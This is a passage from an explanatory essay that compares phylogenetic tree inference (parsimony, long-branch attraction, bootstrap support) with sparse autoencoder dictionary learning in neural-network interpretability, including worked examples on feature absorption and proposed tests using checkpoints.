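| Branch | Gene 1, true tree AB\|CD | Gene 2, true tree AB\|CD | Both genes together, as one tree AC\|BD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.303 |
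| B | 0.34 | 0.075 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.175 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.100 |
| Central | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.094 |

To check that the data are the same, let $\theta = 1 - 2p$ for a branch with change probability $p$. The share of traits in which two species match, minus the share in which they differ, equals the product of the $\theta$ values along the path between them. For A and B, the product is $0.8 \times 0.32 = 0.256$ in gene 1 and zero in gene 2, so the average is 0.128. On the single tree AC|BD, the path from A to B also crosses the central branch, so the product is $0.394 \times 0.4 \times 0.812 = 0.128$.

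The two descriptions also give the same values for the other five pairs of species and for the one remaining quantity, which compares all four species at once. This quantity is the product of the $\theta$ values on the four outer branches, and it equals 0.082 under both descriptions. These seven numbers determine how often every pattern occurs, so the two descriptions agree on every pattern. Out of 1,000 traits, for example, both predict that 74 pair A with B, 80 pair A with C and 53 pair A with D.

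Parsimony would select AC|BD from the combined data. So would likelihood with one set of branch lengths, and the fit would be perfect. A likelihood method that allowed two sets could fit the data equally well with either tree, since the two sets may also be identical. Neither a better search nor more traits of the same kind could show which tree is correct.

Matsen and Steel's theorem applies to traits with two states. DNA has four, and the additional patterns can sometimes distinguish trees that two-state traits cannot. The theorem also does not imply that most mixtures produce the same data as another tree, because the branch lengths have to satisfy exact equations.

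In the invented example, knowing which gene each trait came from would break the tie. Likelihood applied to gene 1 alone would recover AB|CD.

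## How far the parallel with phylogenetics holds

Parsimony favours the tree with the fewest evolutionary changes, and an SAE's objective favours a dictionary that reproduces the activations with few or small coefficients. Either criterion can favour a wrong answer because it is simpler. No published work appears to apply phylogenetic parsimony to sparse decomposition, so the comparison is an analogy, and the conclusions below are arguments rather than findings.

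Existing work linking the two fields has other aims. *What Do You See in Common?* (2024) uses a neural network to search for traits that species inherited from a common ancestor, and *Quantifying Avian Morphological Evolution through Deep Representation Learning* (2026) tests whether a network's representations of birds reflect their ancestry. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a note he calls speculative, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares convergent evolution with the tendency of separate networks to learn the same features. Interpretability researchers welcome such convergence as a sign that a feature is real, whereas in biology it misleads researchers trying to infer ancestry.

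| Phylogenetics | Sparse decomposition | How well they correspond |
|---|---|---|
| Number of evolutionary changes | Number of active latents | Close. Both methods add up a cost over all observations, but an SAE also trades that cost against reconstruction error. |
| Homoplasy | One activation that several codes reproduce | Partial. Both leave an observation open to several explanations. Homoplasy is an event in history, while the ambiguity between codes comes from how the directions are arranged. |
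| Long-branch attraction | Latents that merge features which occur together | Close when L0 is too low. Looser for a parent and child, because the activations may not contain the answer. |
| Bootstrap support for a grouping | Agreement between random starts | Different procedures, but neither can expose a flawed objective. |
| Added species | Added models, layers or checkpoints | Weak. More varied text is a closer match. |

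### Support and sampling

To *bootstrap* a tree, biologists repeatedly resample their data, each time drawing traits at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many as in the original. They build a tree from each sample and count how often a grouping appears. *Inferring the Deep Past from Molecular Data* warns that this measures uncertainty only under the assumed model of evolution. In the earlier four-species example, a typical set of 1,000 traits would give the wrong grouping more than 99.9 per cent support. *Long branch attraction, taxon sampling, and the earliest angiosperms* argues that the same error occurred in a study that placed the grasses outside all other flowering plants.

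Retraining an SAE on the same data from a different random start tests only whether training keeps finding the same solution. Resampling the text and retraining would be closer to a bootstrap.

Adding species can correct a tree because a species that joins partway along a long branch splits it in two. If a trait has a 0.4 chance of changing along the whole branch, it has a 0.28 chance of changing along each half. In the four-species example, parsimony fails only above 0.3, so halving the long branches might be enough, although that threshold does not carry over exactly to larger trees. *Highly Incomplete Taxa Can Rescue Phylogenetic Analyses* tests this explanation by adding 12 species with incomplete data to sets of four.

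Another model or layer splits nothing in this way, because it has its own features and directions. The closer counterpart is text in which linked features come apart. Suppose a child feature occurs with its parent at rate $J$ and without it at rate $S$, and the child's latent has taken in a small amount $\delta$ of the parent's direction. Each joint occurrence then saves about $\lambda\delta$ in L1 penalty, and each lone occurrence adds a reconstruction error of about $\delta^2$. With perpendicular directions and the best non-negative codes, the total is smallest at

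$$\delta \approx \frac{\lambda J}{2S}.$$

Ten times as much text of the same kind multiplies $J$ and $S$ by the same factor, so $\delta$ does not change. Adding text in which the child occurs without its parent reduces $\delta$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\delta$ is about 0.1 if the child occurs alone half as often as with its parent, and 0.05 if the two are equally common. No such text exists for a strict hierarchy such as dog and animal, because every dog is an animal.

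### When more data does not help

The analogy's strongest claim is that both methods can make errors that more data does not correct. This happens whenever the wrong answer has a lower expected loss per observation than the right one, because its advantage grows in proportion to the number of observations, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number.

A close phylogenetic counterpart comes from cancer research. Satas, Myers and Shah (2026), in *Statistical Inconsistency of Error-correction Objectives for Perfect Phylogenies*, study trees of tumour cells under the assumption that each mutation arises once and is never lost, which rules out homoplasy. Sequencing data still contain errors, so researchers look for the tree that requires the fewest corrections. Satas and colleagues prove that, for any error rates above zero and below one half, there are trees and branch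 lengths for which this method converges on a wrong tree.

Some sequencing errors need no correction under a particular tree because they match one of its branches. Suppose cells A, B, C and D all carry a mutation, but sequencing misses it in D. A tree that first pairs A with B and C with D needs one correction. A tree that joins A and B, then adds C and finally D, needs none, because it has a branch leading to exactly A, B and C. If sequencing misses a mutation 20 per cent of the time, it misses only D for about 10 per cent of the mutations that all four cells carry. It misses only A and B for 2.6 per cent, and only the paired tree fits that pattern without correction. An SAE's child latent has a similar effect when it supplies the parent's direction, because it makes the parent's latent unnecessary.

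How often this matters depends on the branch lengths. In simulations of trees with nine cells and realistic error rates, Satas and colleagues found that a wrong neighbouring tree beat the true one in about 0.1 per cent of cases when branch lengths were nearly equal, and in 51 per cent when branches leading to larger groups tended to be longer.

Likelihood can correct long-branch attraction by finding the right tree from the same four-species data. In the parent and child example with fixed strengths, however, the true and merged pairs cannot be distinguished from activations alone, so that case is closer to Matsen and Steel's mixtures. An SAE with too low an L0 is a better match for long-branch attraction, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered the true features from the same data at the correct L0. When they let the features overlap slightly, an SAE with too low an L0 still mixed correlated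 features, though the results were somewhat noisier.

### Larger dictionaries

Adding latents may help in cases where adding data does not. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is exactly a sparse, non-negative sum of fixed directions. They prove that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features can recover the most common features, and that larger dictionaries recover more. The proof requires that the dictionary's loss be within a constant factor of the best possible and that its sparsity limit match the data.

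The guarantee covers each feature that is more common, by some constant factor, than all the features too rare to fit in the dictionary combined. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the guarantee covers on the order of 100 features for a dictionary of 10,000. In simulations, the recovered share was much larger.

A related theorem covers parent and child features. It avoids the merging problem by requiring their strengths to vary widely. When a parent and child occur together, their combined activations then fill part of a plane, which a single merged latent cannot reproduce. Features that always occur together still cannot be separated.

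Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into one vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more) in each of five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. In three sets of labelled hierarchies, including word prefixes and places, at every level average recovery was best in one of the two largest SAEs.

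In 2024, Chanin and colleagues concluded that varying an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to remove absorption. Newer results from Peng and colleagues weaken that conclusion but do not overturn it. As the SAEs grew, recovery of the general feature for words starting with "a" fell and then rose. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents (L0) as the largest, which suggests that tight limits on L0 had caused it. But features could also persist across sizes, or recur across seeds, because the training objective favours merging. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not prove that atomic features exist.

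### When training misses the optimum

Parsimony's inconsistency concerns the best-scoring tree, and Cui and colleagues likewise define recovery by the dictionary that minimizes the loss. In Plascencia's experiment, trained SAEs reached neither the true dictionary nor the merged one that theory predicts, so a flawed optimum alone cannot explain why they failed to recover the true dictionary.

Biologists also face a search problem, because the number of possible unrooted trees grows from three for four species to more than two million for ten. But they can compute the parsimony score of any proposed tree exactly and quickly. To score a dictionary, researchers need a code for every activation, and a weak encoder can give a good dictionary a poor score. Training can also stop at a poor local solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites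 evidence that false minima are common even in simple two-layer ReLU networks.

Better algorithms can fix this kind of failure. Choi and colleagues report that their method, which optimizes the code for each activation, also improved agreement between runs on real vision and language models. Agreement was 17.6 per cent higher for dictionaries and 35.9 per cent higher for codes than the average of six types of SAE.

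Experiments with planted features can show whether a failure to recover them comes from the objective or from the search. If training starts at the true dictionary and moves away, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, the problem is the objective, or at least the objective as the encoder computes it. The problem is the search if training stays at the true dictionary when started there but never reaches it from a random start.

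### Where the analogy breaks down

A species tree describes events that happened, whether or not anyone can reconstruct them, although genes can pass between lineages and so have histories that differ from the species tree. By contrast, a network may have no unique list of features. Peng and colleagues prove uniqueness only by assuming that activations are sparse sums of sufficiently varied features. Then any exact dictionary with fewer directions than there are features must, for some inputs, use at least twice as many directions as the true dictionary does. They add that such a strong conclusion could be evidence against the assumption.

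Researchers have far more access to neural networks than biologists have to evolutionary history. *Maximum Likelihood Inference of Small Trees in the Presence of Long Branches* notes that conclusive evidence of long-branch attraction is hard to find because nobody knows the true tree for real data. Network researchers can read all of a network's weights, edit an activation and measure the effect, or retrain the network on different text. This access makes errors easier to detect, but it does not define what a true feature is.

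Superposition also has no counterpart in homoplasy. When bats and dolphins share an amino acid, biologists can usually identify it easily but are uncertain about its history. A number in an activation may combine contributions from dozens of features, so an SAE has to separate them before anyone can interpret them. Bulk sequencing of a tumour, which pools DNA from many cells, would be a closer biological comparison.

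### What the remedies suggest for SAEs

Likelihood methods replace a count of changes with an explicit model of how the data arose. In one sense, an SAE with an L1 penalty already has such a model. Up to constants, its loss is the negative logarithm of a probability in which reconstruction errors are Gaussian and feature strengths follow an exponential distribution. But training scores only one code for each activation. Satas and colleagues show why this matters in their setting, where choosing the tree and the position of every mutation together by maximum likelihood still minimizes a weighted count of corrections and remains inconsistent.

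Satas and colleagues speculate that summing over all possible positions would help. For an SAE, this would mean keeping every plausible code along with its probability. A probabilistic model could represent the ambiguity between codes that Nelson and colleagues describe. It would also have to allow features to depend on one another. A model that assumes they are independent would still favour the merged pair, as the comparison of description lengths showed.

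Averaging over unknowns can itself introduce bias. Bayesian inference averages over possible branch lengths, and Kolaczkowski and Thornton (2009), in *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, found that it tended to group long branches together even when it used the true model and the true distribution of branch lengths. They also found that more data made the bias worse.

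Another remedy is to test whether the model fits. *A Novel Test for Absolute Fit of Evolutionary Models* distinguishes relative fit, or how well a model does compared with others, from absolute fit, or whether it would produce data like those observed. Most phylogenetic studies measure only relative fit, and so does a researcher who picks the SAE with the highest explained variance. *The Prevalence and Impact of Model Violations in Phylogenetic Analysis* (Naser-Khdour, Minh and colleagues, 2019) tested standard assumptions about sequence evolution on 3,572 sections of 35 published data sets. About 24 per cent of the sections violated them. In a quarter of the data sets, the full data gave a significantly different tree from the sections that passed.

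Simulation can also show whether a method favours one answer regardless of the truth. *Lack of support for Deuterostomia prompts reinterpretation of the first Bilateria* questions a long-accepted grouping of animals that includes vertebrates and sea urchins. It simulates sequences under three rival trees and reports that conditions which produce systematic error favour the accepted grouping. SAE researchers could similarly generate artificial activations from two rival dictionaries, one with merged features and one with separate features, and train an SAE on each set. If the SAE returned merged latents in both cases, finding merged latents in a real network would be weak evidence that the network's own features are merged.

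Biologists also remove one long branch and check whether the other moves. Similarly, for the word "short", researchers could retrain the SAE without any text that activates the "short" latent. If the latent for words starting with S then responded to "short", absorption would probably explain why it hadn't before. This test doesn't require a list of true features, but removing text may change other latents too.

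The snake mitochondria case showed the value of evidence that does not share the original error. Among the methods that Shi and colleagues survey, decomposing the trained weights checks an SAE more independently than a supervised probe does, because the probe reads the same activations as the SAE.

### Studying features as they develop

Developers can also save copies of a network, called checkpoints, throughout training, which gives researchers a record that biologists rarely have. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra argues for using these checkpoints. She compares analyzing a finished network to explaining an animal's traits while ignoring evolution. A structure that mattered early in training may have since lost its function, like the human tailbone.

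In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Preventing these neurons from developing during training improves the classifier, even though they look essential. An SAE could recover such a neuron's direction perfectly without showing that the network needs it. Removing the neuron after training might not show this either, because the damage could come from its interactions with the rest of the network.

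In one experiment, Saphra and her co-authors trained text classifiers from different random seeds and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters, which predicted how they would generalize to new data. The clusters might have been separate solutions, or one might have contained slower models that would eventually join the other. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued, although some other models moved to the better cluster. Training could therefore trap a model in one kind of solution. When SAEs from different seeds disagree, checkpoints could also show whether they have found different solutions or have only progressed at different speeds.

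Saphra accepts that causal claims still require interventions. A structure that appears just before an ability may have helped produce it, or both may depend on something else.

Checkpoints might also help with absorption. If a network learns a general feature before a more specific one, an SAE trained on an early checkpoint could find the general feature before anything can absorb it. Researchers could then look for that feature in the finished network. Pythia, one of the model families in the SAE studies, has public checkpoints, so the test is feasible. But directions may rotate during training, so researchers would have to compare the inputs that activate each latent as well as the angles between directions.
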